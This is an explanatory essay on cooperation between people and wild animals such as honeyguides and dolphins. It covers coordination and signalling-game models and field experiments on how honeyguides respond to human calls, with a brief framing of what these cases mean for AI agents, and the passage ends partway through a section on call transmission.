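# Stable Cooperation Between Agents With Different Minds and No Shared Language: Evidence From Human–Animal Partnerships and Its Use for AI

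## Cooperation between people and wild animals: terms and known cases

In a few places, people and wild animals get food together. Biologists call this human–wildlife cooperation. Nobody has bred, tamed or trained the animals for the work. The surviving partnerships are with the greater honeyguide, an African bird, and with dolphins in southern Brazil and Myanmar. Orcas, and probably wolves, once hunted with people.

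Yao men in the Niassa reserve in northern Mozambique find honey by following honeyguides, brown birds slightly bigger than a sparrow. The men walk through the bush making a loud trill followed by a grunt. A honeyguide approaches with a chattering call and then moves from tree to tree. The men follow the sound, typically for several hundred metres, until the bird stops and its chatter dwindles. They search the branches overhead and knock on trunks with their axes to bring the bees out. When they find the nest, they raise a burning bundle of dry wood and green leaves to it on a sapling, and the smoke drives the bees into a tight swarm on a nearby branch. The men then fell the tree, chop the nest open and take the comb. Many leave some wax on a bed of fresh leaves, and the bird flies down to eat after they have gone. *One good turn* (Spottiswoode, 2017) describes such hunts from three years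 of work with the Yao and explains why each side needs the other. Honeyguides can digest wax and are much better than people at finding nests. But the bees can sting a bird to death, so it needs people to open the nest.

Honey-hunters cannot agree with a honeyguide beforehand on how much wax they will leave, and the bird cannot promise to lead them all the way to a nest. Neither can know what the other intends, yet each has to act before the other has done its part. A honeyguide that calls loudly for a hunter also makes itself easier for birds of prey to find. The hunter may walk for nothing. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a hunt the researchers joined on which no bird led the group to a nest. Any account of such an arrangement has to explain why it lasts at all, let alone for generations.

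*The ecology and evolution of human-wildlife cooperation* (Cram, van der Wal and colleagues, 2022), the main survey of the animal cases, lists among its open questions whether these partnerships could inspire cooperation between robots. A similar puzzle arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps on their own, because they now have to work with people and with other agents whose training and goals they cannot inspect. Most of these agents share a human language with their partners, so "no shared language" only partly applies to them.

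### What counts as cooperation

A *mutualism* is an interaction between two species from which both gain on balance, whether or not they coordinate. Vultures that eat human waste and bats that eat the insects around houses are both in mutualisms with people. *Human–wildlife cooperation* is a mutualism in which a person and a free-living animal each adjust their behaviour to the other's to reach an outcome that benefits both. Guiana dolphins in south-eastern Brazil drive fish against nets that fishers have fixed to posts and left there, and both sides probably catch more as a result. But Cram and colleagues know of no evidence that the dolphins indicate where to put a net, or that the fishers try to attract dolphins to it, so this counts as a mutualism but not as cooperation.

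Some definitions require more than adjustment. *Worlds that collide* (2025) refers to intentional behaviour directed at a goal that both species share. Adjustment is the safer test, because people watching a hunt can see whether a honeyguide changes what it does when a person calls or follows, but they cannot see what the bird has in mind.

A *signal* is an act that an animal or person produces to change another's behaviour. A *cue* is information that another can use, though nobody produced it to inform. The honeyguide's chatter is a signal, since the birds use that call only when guiding. A raven above a herd may be only a cue to a hunter. Dolphins are harder to classify. Fishers in Brazil wait for particular dolphin movements before they throw their nets. They treat those movements as signals, though a dolphin chasing fish might make them anyway. The dolphin studies use the word "cue"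 for these movements but don't establish whether they are signals.

The definition excludes domestication because people take control of the animal's breeding or care over generations. It also excludes captive training, as with falcons and fishing cormorants, whose owners teach them to help. An owner can keep an animal working by controlling its food or freedom, but a honey hunter has no such control over a honeyguide, which can fly away.

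One-sided exploitation does not count as cooperation either. Biologists call taking food that another animal has caught *kleptoparasitism*. Fishers in some places reportedly take fish that humpback dolphins have cornered, and dolphins elsewhere take fish from fishing boats. *Commensalism* is a relationship in which one side gains and the other is unaffected.

### The known cases

According to Cram and colleagues, people may have cooperated with as many as 16 wild species, but the evidence for many of these is too limited to be sure. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team, examines which of the better-known cases are still active. The table combines the two reviews with later reports. Its last column grades the evidence for each case, from controlled experiments down to oral history.

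| Animal and place | What the animal supplies | What people supply | Status | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater honeyguide, sub-Saharan Africa | Location of bees' nests | Smoke and axes; leftover wax | Active in scattered areas, gone from many | Strong: experiments and harvest records |
| Lahille's bottlenose dolphin, southern Brazil | Herds mullet inshore; prompts the cast | Nets that break up the school | Active at two or three of five sites | Strong: measured success on both sides |
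| Irrawaddy dolphin, Myanmar | Herds fish towards fishers | Sounds that attract dolphins; cast nets | Active, but few dolphins remain | Good for fishers' gains, indirect for dolphins' |
| Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin, eastern Australia | Herded fish towards fishers | Nets and spears; some fish handed over | Ended in 1930 | Moderate: historical accounts |
| Orca, Twofold Bay, Australia | Found and harried whales; alerted whalers | Harpoons; left the tongue | About 1830 to 1926 | Moderate: detailed history, no measured gains |
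| Orca, Chukotka, Russia | Herded whales and other sea mammals | Killed the prey and shared it | Inactive | Limited: historical reports |
| Grey wolf, mainly North America | Located and exhausted large prey | Spears and bows; a share of the meat | Inactive | Weakest: Indigenous accounts and hypotheses |

The honeyguide partnership is the largest by far. Mongabay's *Birds guide honey hunters to most of their harvest in Mozambican reserve* (2025) reports research estimating that the birds contribute three-quarters of the honey that hunters collect in Niassa. About 500 hunters there take about 14,000 litres a year with the birds' help. In Eswatini, where boys hunt honey mostly for fun while they herd cattle, Nhlabatsi and colleagues interviewed 80 honey hunters, of whom 77 had used honeyguides. This is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because the researchers recruited people by radio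 advertisement and first asked callers to explain how hunting with a honeyguide works. But it shows that the partnership can continue where hardly anyone earns money from it.

Sources disagree about how many sites in Brazil are still active. Van der Wal and colleagues count three active sites and two inactive ones, but Mongabay, an environmental news service, reported in the same year that only the dolphins at Laguna and Tramandaí still cooperate. The difference may be due to places like Torres, where just two dolphins sometimes worked with fishers and illegal fishing killed one of them. The Star's *Century-old cooperation* (2026) reported in January that the practice continues in Myanmar, but National Geographic's *The world’s 'sweetest' dolphin is facing extinction* estimates that there are fewer than 100 Irrawaddy dolphins in the river.

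Cooperation between people and wolves is a doubtful case. Numerous Indigenous accounts describe them hunting bison together, and the idea fits what each species does well, but the scientific literature has no detailed first-hand description. The record would be thin even if such cooperation had been common, because settlers killed the wolves and displaced the communities that knew them, and some Indigenous groups are reluctant to disclose culturally sensitive knowledge to outsiders.

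New cases may still turn up. In Crystal River, Florida, a fishing guide named Justin Dymond takes clients out at night to shoot fish with bows, and wild bottlenose dolphins follow the boat for hours. The dolphins flush fish out of rocks and oyster beds and eat some, and the clients shoot at others that flee. National Geographic's *This Florida Angler Saw Dolphins as a Nuisance* (2026) calls it the first known partnership of its kind in the United States. Sarasota Dolphin Research Program's *A Nighttime Rescue in Crystal River* says only that the dolphins appear to fish cooperatively with him. Both accounts are descriptive and don't measure what the dolphins gain. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and several other honeyguide species are also candidates, but there is no proof that these birds actively seek people out.

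Cram and colleagues find that in all the established cases, the animal locates or gathers the food and a tool-using human makes it available to both. Dolphins find fish by echolocation in water too murky for a fisher to see through. Honeyguides may find bees' nests by smell. People bring fire, axes, nets and harpoons. Cooperation brings large gains, at least for the humans, whose gains are better measured. Honey hunters guided by the birds find nests up to five times as fast as unguided ones, and fishers working with dolphins in Brazil and Myanmar catch three to seven times as much as they do without them.

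Neither partner needs the other to survive. Honeyguides also eat insects, dolphins also fish without people, and people have other food, so either side can leave. The pattern rests on only a few cases, and Cram and colleagues acknowledge that there may be partnerships unknown to science that provide shelter or protection instead of food. Crystal River doesn't quite fit the pattern, because the lights on the boat there help the dolphins find the fish.

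### Matching and temptation

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two problems that a partnership can face. One is the *coordination game*, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice and more than one match is possible. Suppose a hunter can trill or whistle, and a bird can learn to answer one sound or the other. In each cell below, the hunter's payoff comes first and the bird's second; the numbers are invented.

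| | Bird answers trills | Bird answers whistles |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter trills** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter whistles** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Nobody in this game has a reason to cheat, and the only difficulty is settling on the same signal. Either match is stable once it exists. A match that persists because everyone expects the others to keep to it is a *convention*, and it need not be the best one available. If all the birds answer whistles, a hunter who switches to the trill drops from 2 to 0, although everybody would be better off if hunters and birds all switched to it. Real honeyguides are less selective than the birds in the table. Hunters in Eswatini use many different whistles, some of them blown on plastic balls from roll-on deodorants, and honeyguides still come.

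In the *prisoner's dilemma*, which has a different structure, the hunter chooses whether to leave wax, and the bird chooses whether to make the effort to lead the hunter.

| | Bird leads | Bird does not lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter leaves wax** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Hunter takes everything** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the bird leads, the hunter gets 5 by taking everything and 3 by sharing. If the bird does not lead, the hunter gets 1 by taking everything and 0 by sharing. The hunter therefore gets more by taking everything in either case. The bird's payoffs follow the same pattern, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The problem is temptation, and a common language would do little about it, because a promise does not change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, one sentence ("I'll trill") would be enough, because the speaker has every reason to mean it.

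Both games cover a single encounter between partners who work out what to do. To study which behaviours last in a population, biologists use the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. It is a behaviour that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. If E(X, Y) is the payoff to behaviour X when it meets behaviour Y, then S is stable when, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). While T is rare, nearly every encounter is with S, so payoffs against T matter only when the payoffs against S are equal.

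With two species, the stability test is applied to each species separately, because hunters play only against birds. Each common behaviour has to do strictly better than any rare alternative in its own species. The pair in which hunters trill and birds answer trills passes, and so does the inferior pair that uses whistles. The pair in which hunters leave wax and birds lead fails, because a rare hunter who takes everything earns 5 while the others earn 3, so taking everything spreads. The pair in which hunters take everything and birds don't lead passes, which shows that a stable pair can still give a poor result.

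The word "rare" matters too, because a single newcomer with a new call won't change what the others do, but a large enough group can shift the whole population. If a share p of the hunters trill, a bird that answers trills gets 3p on average and a bird that answers whistles gets 2(1 − p), so answering trills does better once p exceeds 0.4. The arithmetic is the same whether a behaviour spreads through genes or through copying.

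Real partnerships can have both problems at once, and an observer may find it hard to tell which one caused a failure. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) notes that people sometimes fail to harvest the nest or reward the bird, and that a honeyguide sometimes stops guiding before it reaches any destination. The bird may have lost track of the hunters, or it may have had too little to gain from going on. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* (2025) reports that the mutualism in the Brazilian fishery can turn into commensalism or kleptoparasitism when dolphins and fishers are not synchronized or when prey is scarce. Poor synchrony is a failure of matching, while scarcity makes the other side's share worth taking.

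Honey hunters can be tempted to withhold the honeyguides' reward, even though people mostly want the honey and the birds want the wax. Mongabay's 2022 report says that experienced hunters among the Awer of Kenya and the Hadza of Tanzania withhold wax on purpose, because a bird that is still hungry will lead them to another nest.

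## How a partnership and its first signals can begin

How these partnerships began is mostly conjecture, because behaviour leaves no fossils and, as Cram and colleagues warn, what people and animals do today may differ from what they did at first. An explanation has to cover why the two sides came together and how a call or a splash came to mean anything when they could not agree on its meaning beforehand.

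### Why the two sides come together

Cram and colleagues identify six existing interactions between people and wild animals that could turn into cooperation. Animals may have gained from people, or people from animals, at no cost to the other. Animals may have stolen food from people, or people from animals. Both may have gained without coordinating. Or people may have joined a partnership that the animal already had with another species.

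Several of these routes begin with a *by-product benefit*, a gain that one partner gets from something the other does for its own benefit. Neither has to trust or understand the other at that stage. Cooperation starts when one partner changes its behaviour to gain more and the other adjusts in turn.

Two such stories fit the honeyguide. In the first, birds scavenged wax from messy harvests and began following honey hunters. The birds already knew where other nests were, so a bird that called to people and led them there would have eaten more often. In the second, people started the partnership by using the birds as a cue. Honeyguides of several species are hard to spot except near bees' nests, so seeing one meant that honey was close, and a hunter who opened the nest fed the bird without meaning to. The birds began calling later, which helped people find nests faster.

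The behaviour of young honeyguides suggests that the partnership is old, though it doesn't decide between these two stories. Spottiswoode and Wood, in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), note that honeyguides try to guide people within weeks of fledging. They grow up in the nests of other species, so they have no honeyguide parent to copy. They also try to guide in regions where people rarely follow. The urge to guide therefore seems to be innate, although the birds probably learn which human calls to answer. Selection needs many generations to produce an innate urge, so the partnership is unlikely to have started as a trick that a few birds picked up in recent centuries.

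We can only guess how old the partnership between people and honeyguides is. Wax-eating honeyguides and honey-making bees have both lived in Africa for at least three million years, and by about 2.6 million years ago early humans had stone tools that could break open a nest. People could not have used smoke to calm the bees until they controlled fire, which Spottiswoode and Wood place between 1.5 million and 350,000 years ago, but leaves, fungal spores or water can also calm bees. These dates show when cooperation became possible, which could be long before it happened. Cram and colleagues think the partnership probably began before *Homo sapiens* appeared, some 300,000 years ago.

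Honeyguides may have first led another honey-eater, such as the honey badger, before people took its place. Cram and colleagues find the reports of birds guiding badgers poorly supported. They also mention that human hunters could have replaced wolves as partners of ravens, which may lead wolves to prey and then feed on the carcass. This is a guess, and nobody has confirmed that ravens cooperate with people.

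The partnership at Laguna in Brazil is far younger and dates from the late 1800s. Dolphins often drive fish against obstacles without people. Fishers may have begun by stealing the cornered fish, after which the dolphins learned to time their drives and catch the trapped fish. Alternatively, fishers who couldn't see into the murky water may have watched the dolphins to find fish, and there were enough for both. Cram and colleagues call the theft explanation plausible for several Brazilian sites, but the known history of Laguna doesn't favour it over the other.

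The date is evidence against the idea that the dolphins evolved an inherited tendency to work with people, because dolphins breed too slowly for one to have evolved since then. Partnerships with dolphins and orcas have also arisen and disappeared several times independently, some apparently starting in recent decades, as one would expect if the animals learn the behaviour.

At Twofold Bay in Australia, orcas began cooperating around 1830 with whaling crews that included Scottish immigrants and Yuin people. This date doesn't rule out earlier dealings between orcas and the Yuin. The cooperation came to involve up to 30 orcas that people knew individually. Orcas typically eat a whale's tongue and leave the blubber and meat, so people could have scavenged from their kills without depriving the orcas of food. Each side could then have found that hunting together was quicker. This explanation is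 also conjecture.

The origin of the partnership with wolves is the least certain. In one version, wolves scavenged around human camps about 12,000 years ago, until people learned to hunt with them and eventually took control of their breeding. Critics reply that wolves rarely scavenge and that people at the time may not have left enough waste to attract them. Cram and colleagues also cite a date of about 40,000 years ago for domestication, long before the scavenging that supposedly led to it. In some Indigenous accounts, people first learned from wolves how to drive prey into ravines or deep snow, then joined them in doing it. Wolves may have been domesticated about six separate times, so more than one version could be true.

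The idea that partnerships begin with animals stealing from people has the least support, because people usually drive thieves away. Fishers in Brazil and Myanmar do let dolphins take some fish from their nets, but they do so within a partnership that is already beneficial.

All of these routes also require an animal that will come near people, and most wild animals avoid people. Cram and colleagues suggest that the partner species may be less wary of unfamiliar things. Wolves, dolphins and orcas may also have found it easier to start cooperating with people because they already cooperate with their own kind.

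### How an act acquires a meaning

A shared interest in fish doesn't determine what a splash means. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used what is now called a *signalling game* to show that people don't need an existing language to agree on what words mean.

The game has a sender, who can see which of several states the world is in, and a receiver, who cannot. The sender produces a signal, the receiver sees it and chooses an act, and both win if the act suits the state. The signals have no meaning at the start. A *signalling system* is a pair of habits in which the sender gives a different signal in each state and the receiver answers each signal with the act that suits that state, so both always win. With two states and two signals there are two such systems, one the reverse of the other, and the choice between them is a convention because they work equally well.

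Lewis explained how players could settle on a signalling system by assuming that they were rational and had *common knowledge*: each knows the relevant facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. That assumption is far-fetched for a fisher and a dolphin. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced the players' reasoning with natural selection or simple learning. Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016) point out in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* that Skyrms's learners need only recognise a payoff and keep a record of what led to it.

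### A worked example

Suppose a dolphin knows whether the fish are near or far, and each is equally likely. It can roll, or it can slap the water. A fisher sees the movement but not the fish, and makes a short or long cast. If the cast suits the distance, both eat. This example is invented, but *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, analyses a game with the same rules.

Balls in urns represent each player's habits. The dolphin has one urn for "near" and one for "far", and each starts with one ball marked "roll" and one marked "slap". The fisher has one urn for each of these movements, and each starts with one "short" ball and one "long" ball. To act, a player draws a ball at random from the urn that fits the situation and puts it back. If they succeed, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn, and if they fail, the urns stay the same.

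On the first try, the fisher is equally likely to make either cast, so the chance of success is one in two. Suppose the fish are near, the dolphin rolls, and the fisher casts short. The dolphin's "near" urn now holds two "roll" balls and one "slap" ball, and the fisher's "roll" urn holds two "short" balls and one "long" ball.

If the fish are near next time, the dolphin rolls with probability 2/3, and the fisher answers a roll with a short cast with probability 2/3. The dolphin slaps with probability 1/3, and the fisher answers a slap with a short cast half the time. The chance of success is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or 61%. If the fish are far, the chance is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or 42%, which is worse than before because the fisher is now more likely to cast short after any roll. The average of the two chances is 37/72, or 51.4%.

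So one success barely raises the pair's chance of succeeding on the next try, to 37 in 72. But if that try succeeds, it is about twice as likely to strengthen the code "roll for near, slap for far" (25 chances in 72) as the reverse code (12 in 72). The table follows one possible run and leaves out the failures, which add no balls.

| Latest success | "Near" urn: roll, slap | "Far" urn: roll, slap | Chance that the next try succeeds |
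|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 50.0% |
| Near, roll, short cast | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 51.4% |
| Far, slap, long cast | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 55.6% |
| Near, slap, short cast | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 51.4% |
| After more successes | 10, 2 | 2, 10 | 72.2% |
| Later | 100, 4 | 4, 100 | 92.6% |
| Much later | 1,000, 8 | 8, 1,000 | 98.4% |

The third success supports the reverse code and undoes most of the progress. Such setbacks matter less as the urns fill up, because adding one ball to a hundred barely changes the odds.

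The fisher's urns need no columns of their own, because every success adds matching balls on both sides. Call the four counts *a* (near, roll), *b* (near, slap), *c* (far, roll) and *d* (far, slap). The chance of success is then

1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / [2(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

The second term is a square divided by a positive number, so learning never takes the pair below an even chance. When *ad* equals *bc*, the dolphin's movement carries no information, but random draws are enough to move the pair out of this state. Argiento and colleagues showed that reinforcement tends to push *ad* − *bc*, measured in shares of all the balls, further from zero, whether it is positive or negative.

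They proved that in this simplest case the success rate approaches 100% with probability one, and that the two possible codes are equally likely to emerge. If the urns start with unequal contents, the pair still reaches a code, but the odds of each code change. An innate tendency to make a particular movement would work like an urn that starts with many balls of one kind.

Learning is much faster if only one side has to learn. Suppose the dolphin always rolls when the fish are near, because that is how it chases fish there. The fisher's "roll" urn then gains only "short" balls. After eight successes, which take about eleven tries on average, the fisher answers a roll correctly nine times in ten. The roll is still only a cue that the fisher has learned to read.

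### Codes that carry only part of the information

The guarantee does not hold with more than two states. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated 1,000 runs of a million plays each and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80%. About 10% of runs failed with three states, 22% with four and 59% with eight.

*The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example in which learners stay in a poor code because both would have to change together to do better. Adapted to the fishery, suppose the fish can be near, midway or far, and the dolphin can dive as well as roll or slap. It rolls when the fish are near or midway, and slaps or dives at random when they are far. The fisher answers a roll with a short or medium cast at random, and a slap or dive with a long cast. The pair succeeds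 half the time when the fish are near or midway and always when they are far, an average of two in three. If the dolphin alone starts to slap for "midway", the fisher makes a long cast and misses, and the average drops to one in two.

Argiento and colleagues had left open whether reinforcement could settle on such a code or was only slow to leave it. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that, for any number of states and signals, learning can settle on codes in which one state has several signals while another signal covers several states. Hu and colleagues also proved that the expected payoff rises on average and levels off, so a flawed code is still usually an improvement. Barrett's stuck three-state pairs succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third by chance.

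Unequal probabilities make it harder for a code to form, even with two states. If the fish are near 90% of the time, a fisher who ignores the dolphin and always casts short succeeds 90% of the time. The dolphin's movements then don't affect the outcome, so it has no reason to prefer one movement over another. When Barrett made one of three states occur 80% of the time, none of 100 runs reached a full code, and 37 did no better than a receiver who always guesses the common state.

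*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes similar difficulties for evolution in large populations. In the basic game, only full signalling systems are evolutionarily stable. But a population can stay stuck in a poor code, because a rare individual with a new habit may do no better than the rest. The problem is worse when communicating carries a penalty. In one of Skyrms's examples, sending one of the signals lowers the sender's payoff, and listening lowers the receiver's. Each partner earns 1.9 with a full code and 1.67 when the sender avoids the penalised signal and the receiver ignores all signals. The second arrangement is still stable, because anyone who starts signalling or listening alone takes the penalty and gains nothing. A honeyguide's loud call may well carry such a penalty, since it can attract predators.

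Barrett and Zollman found that three forms of forgetting each made learners more likely to reach a good code, because old partial successes no longer reinforced bad habits. Penalizing each failure by removing a ball helps in a similar way. In Barrett's simulations with four states, it raised the share of successful runs from 78% to 99%. With eight states, the same penalty did harm, and a milder one worked better. Spare signals also helped in a smaller batch of three-state runs, where a fourth signal cut failures from 12% to 1.5% and a fifth eliminated them.

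People can develop shared signals in a laboratory. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) had students play for money in groups of six senders and six receivers, with new pairs each round and only abstract symbols as signals. The groups quickly developed shared meanings in the simplest game, but did so less reliably with three states or unequal probabilities, as the theory predicts. However, the students had much more help than wild partners get, because they knew the rules and saw the state, the signal and the response after every round.

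### What a wild partnership has to supply

The model assumes a *common interest*, since every success rewards both players. Fishers and dolphins come close to this if a well-placed net feeds both. The assumption is less secure for honeyguides, because hunters can withhold the wax. When they do, the hunter adds a ball to the urn but the bird doesn't, so the bird's guiding isn't reinforced.

It also assumes a great deal of *repetition*. Even in the two-state game, three of Barrett's 1,000 runs were still below 80% success after a million plays. With four states, 95% of runs were below that level after a thousand plays. This is too slow for a fisher and a dolphin. Either wild partners learn more efficiently than the urns, as the students did, or their problem is easier, for instance because one side's behaviour is already fixed. Individuals in a population can also share the learning by copying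 those who succeed.

Both players also need *feedback*. Each must be able to tell whether a try succeeded, though they can do so in different ways. The fisher can look in the net, and the dolphin can tell by catching a fish. Spike and colleagues point out that both players can learn from a success that they matched, but from a failure each learns only that its own choice didn't work. The reward must also depend on the match. If a dolphin catches just as many fish when the fisher misreads it, it has no reason to change its movements, and only the fisher will learn. Honeyguides face the further difficulty of delay, because they often eat only after the hunters have left, long after the call that began the hunt. With an inherited urge to guide, a young bird wouldn't have to discover the link between calling and food for itself.

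## Calls between honey hunters and honeyguides

Honey hunters and honeyguides signal to each other throughout a hunt, and each responds to what the other has just done. Three field studies, from 1989, 2016 and 2023, tested what people can learn from the birds' behaviour and whether the birds distinguish between human calls.

### The exchange during a hunt

A hunt often starts with a human call. The Boran, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, blow a piercing whistle through clasped fists, a modified snail shell or a hollowed-out palm nut. Isack (1999) writes in *The role of culture, traditions and local knowledge in co-operative honey-hunting* that this whistle carries for several kilometres. The Boran also knock on wood, shout and light smoky fires. The Yao trill and grunt, and the Hadza of northern Tanzania whistle a melody that can last minutes. A honeyguide may also approach someone who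 hasn't called.

The bird flies close, perches where the person can see it and chatters. When the person approaches, it chatters faster and flies towards the nest, showing its white outer tail feathers. It then lands and keeps calling until the person catches up, then flies on.

Hunters keep making sounds while they follow the bird. Of the 77 hunters in Eswatini who had used honeyguides, 74 told Nhlabatsi and colleagues that they do this to hold the bird's attention. Nearly all of those 74 whistle, generally more softly than at the start. About a third speak or sing to the bird, with praise, flirtation or pleas such as "take me there, mama". In Niassa, hunters have separate calls for attracting a bird and for keeping it with them, according to Mongabay's *Honeyguide birds learn local human dialects* (2026).

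The hunters rely on their ears more than their eyes. Only 32 of 210 Boran adults picked out the honeyguide when Isack showed them museum skins of several bird species, but 169 of 300 recognised its guiding call when he played recordings. He attributes this to followers keeping track of the bird by sound while they look for bees and for a way through the thorn bushes.

Near the nest, the honeyguide usually switches to a softer call with longer gaps between the notes, which biologists call the *indication call*. *To Bees or Not to Bees* reports this switch on 17 of 20 recorded hunts that ended at bees, on average 63 metres from the nest. Soon afterwards the bird falls silent and perches nearby. By then it responds little, if at all, to whistles and shouts. When the searching hunter comes close, it moves to another perch, sometimes after circling the nest, and these short flights help the hunter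 find the nest. If the hunter still doesn't find it, the bird eventually leaves, or starts chattering again and heads for another nest. If the hunter does find it, the bird waits for the wax left over from the harvest.

In rare cases, the bird's signals are wrong. In 2018, three of 108 hunts in Niassa ended at a snake and one at a dead bushbaby. The honeyguides fell silent there just as they do at bees, and both birds the researchers recorded had given the indication call on the way. The researchers think the birds most likely remembered the place but forgot what was there. The same team recorded no such mistakes in about 350 successful hunts in other years.

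### What the bird's behaviour tells a follower

Boran honey hunters say they can judge the direction and distance of a bees' nest from a honeyguide's behavior. Hussein Isack and H. U. Reyer tested this claim over three years in northern Kenya and published the results in *Honeyguides and Honey Gatherers* (1989). Isack began the work with only a watch and a compass, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Forget Bees*.

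Isack and Reyer plotted the birds' routes and found that they ran consistently towards the nest. A bird that didn't know where the nest was might also fly in a straight line until it happened on some bees, so the researchers left nests intact, walked back to where they had started and let a bird guide them again. According to Reed College's *Honeyguides*, the bird led them along much the same route each time. When they started from other directions, the birds took different but still direct routes. If there were two nests in the area, the birds led them to the nearer one 88% of the time. The researchers also saw honeyguides peering into nests before dawn, when the bees were docile. All this is good evidence that the birds know in advance where the nests are.

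Three features of the birds' behaviour varied with distance to the bees' nest, as the Boran had said. A honeyguide usually disappears for a while soon after it meets people, and it stayed away longer when the nest was farther off. AnimalWise's *Show Me the Honey! Honeyguides and Humans Team Up at Dinnertime* reports that the bird's stops became closer together as it approached the nest, especially over the last 200 metres. It also perched lower and lower.

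Some of these may not be signals. Isack and Reyer guessed that a honeyguide disappears because it is checking on the nest. If so, the length of its absence is a cue that the Boran have learned to read, even though the bird doesn't stay away to inform them. The measurements confirm that the information is there, but the evidence that hunters use it comes mainly from the hunters' own reports. The benefit of following the bird is clearer. Isack found that a honeyguide cut the average time needed to find a nest by 64%.

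Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, later used GPS to measure the birds' accuracy in Niassa. The details here come from *Honeyguides and humans* (2016), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that reproduces the study's figures. On 58 journeys to different nests, the researchers compared the direction in which the bird led them over the first 40 metres with the direction of the nest. The average difference was 1.7 degrees. Errors to the left and right cancel out in this average, so individual birds could be less precise, but they had no detectable bias to either side and their headings clustered around the right direction. When a bird guided them, people found at least one nest about three-quarters of the time.

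### Does the Yao call mean anything to a honeyguide?

Isack and Reyer had shown that information passes from birds to people. It was less clear what information passes from people to birds, since a honeyguide might come to any human noise. If so, the trill and grunt would only signal that people were nearby, and shouting would work just as well.

Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg played recordings on 72 experimental honey hunts in Niassa. They played one kind of sound per hunt, and used each of three kinds on 24 hunts. The first was the Yao call. The second was a honey hunter calling out Yao words, such as his own name or the word for honey. The third was the call of a ring-necked dove, to check whether the birds respond to any animal sound. The team noted whether a honeyguide guided them and whether they found a bees' nest.

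With the Yao call, the chance of being guided rose from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest rose from 17% to 54%. Loudness didn't explain the difference, since the control sounds were about as loud as the call and the volume of a recording had no effect on the birds' response.

These figures also suggest that the call helps after the bird has arrived. If 66% of walks with the call attract a guide and 54% end at a nest, about four in five guided walks succeed. With the control sounds, only about half do. This fits hunters' reports that calling keeps the bird interested, but with 24 walks per sound, the comparison depends on a few birds.

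The shouted words are the most important control. Honeyguides could tell from them that a person was nearby, but the Yao call still worked better. By the definition used here, the call is a signal, because hunters make it to attract birds, and the birds respond to it as more than evidence that a person is there. But the experiment covered only one population and one human call, so it couldn't establish whether honeyguides learn the call or are born attracted to that kind of sound.

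### Swapping calls between Mozambique and Tanzania

Spottiswoode and Wood played Yao and Hadza calls in both groups' home areas. They made 77 walks, or transects, in Niassa and 75 in the Kidero Hills of northern Tanzania, where the Hadza live. On each walk, they played a recording of the Yao trill and grunt, a Hadza whistle, or, as a control, a Yao or Hadza man shouting his name.

A researcher and two local honey hunters walked in silence while the loudspeaker repeated the sound every five seconds. They walked for up to 15 minutes in Niassa and up to 30 in Tanzania, where they expected fewer honeyguides because it is drier. The team picked the type of sound at random just before each walk and used a different man's recording every time, all set to the same peak volume. Walks on the same day started at least 1.5 kilometres apart, to reduce the chance of meeting the same bird twice. If a honeyguide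 turned up before the loudspeaker was on, perhaps because it had heard the car, the team abandoned the walk.

The table gives the share of walks on which a honeyguide approached and began to guide. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages and the totals.

| Sound | Kidero Hills, Tanzania | Niassa, Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% (22 of 27) | 25.9% (7 of 27) |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% (6 of 25) | 73.1% (19 of 26) |
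| Man shouting his name | 26.1% (6 of 23) | 50% (12 of 24) |

In Tanzania, the local whistle was more than three times as likely to bring a guide as the other two sounds, and the Yao call did no better than a shout. In Mozambique, the local call was about twice as likely to bring one as the other sounds taken together. The honey hunters, who were always the first to notice a bird, could hear which sound was playing, so they may have watched more keenly when it was their own call. But a guiding honeyguide is loud and comes close, so this bias could hardly produce a gap as wide as the one in Tanzania.

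Spottiswoode and Wood considered three explanations. The birds might have an inborn attraction to sounds like these (*sensory bias*). Each call might carry better in its own region (*sensory drive*). Or the birds might learn the calls that local people use.

An inborn attraction to the calls does not explain the results well. If all honeyguides were born attracted to both calls, both should have worked in both places. Instead, the foreign call did no better than a shout in Tanzania, and in Mozambique it attracted fewer birds than a shout.

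The researchers tested whether the calls carry better at home by playing all 77 recordings from the experiment in typical habitat at each site, on days without wind. They measured each sound's volume 3 metres and 30 metres from the speaker. The drop in decibels between the two is the sound's *attenuation*. If transmission explained the birds' preferences, each call should have faded more away from home, and birds should have responded less to the recordings that faded most.

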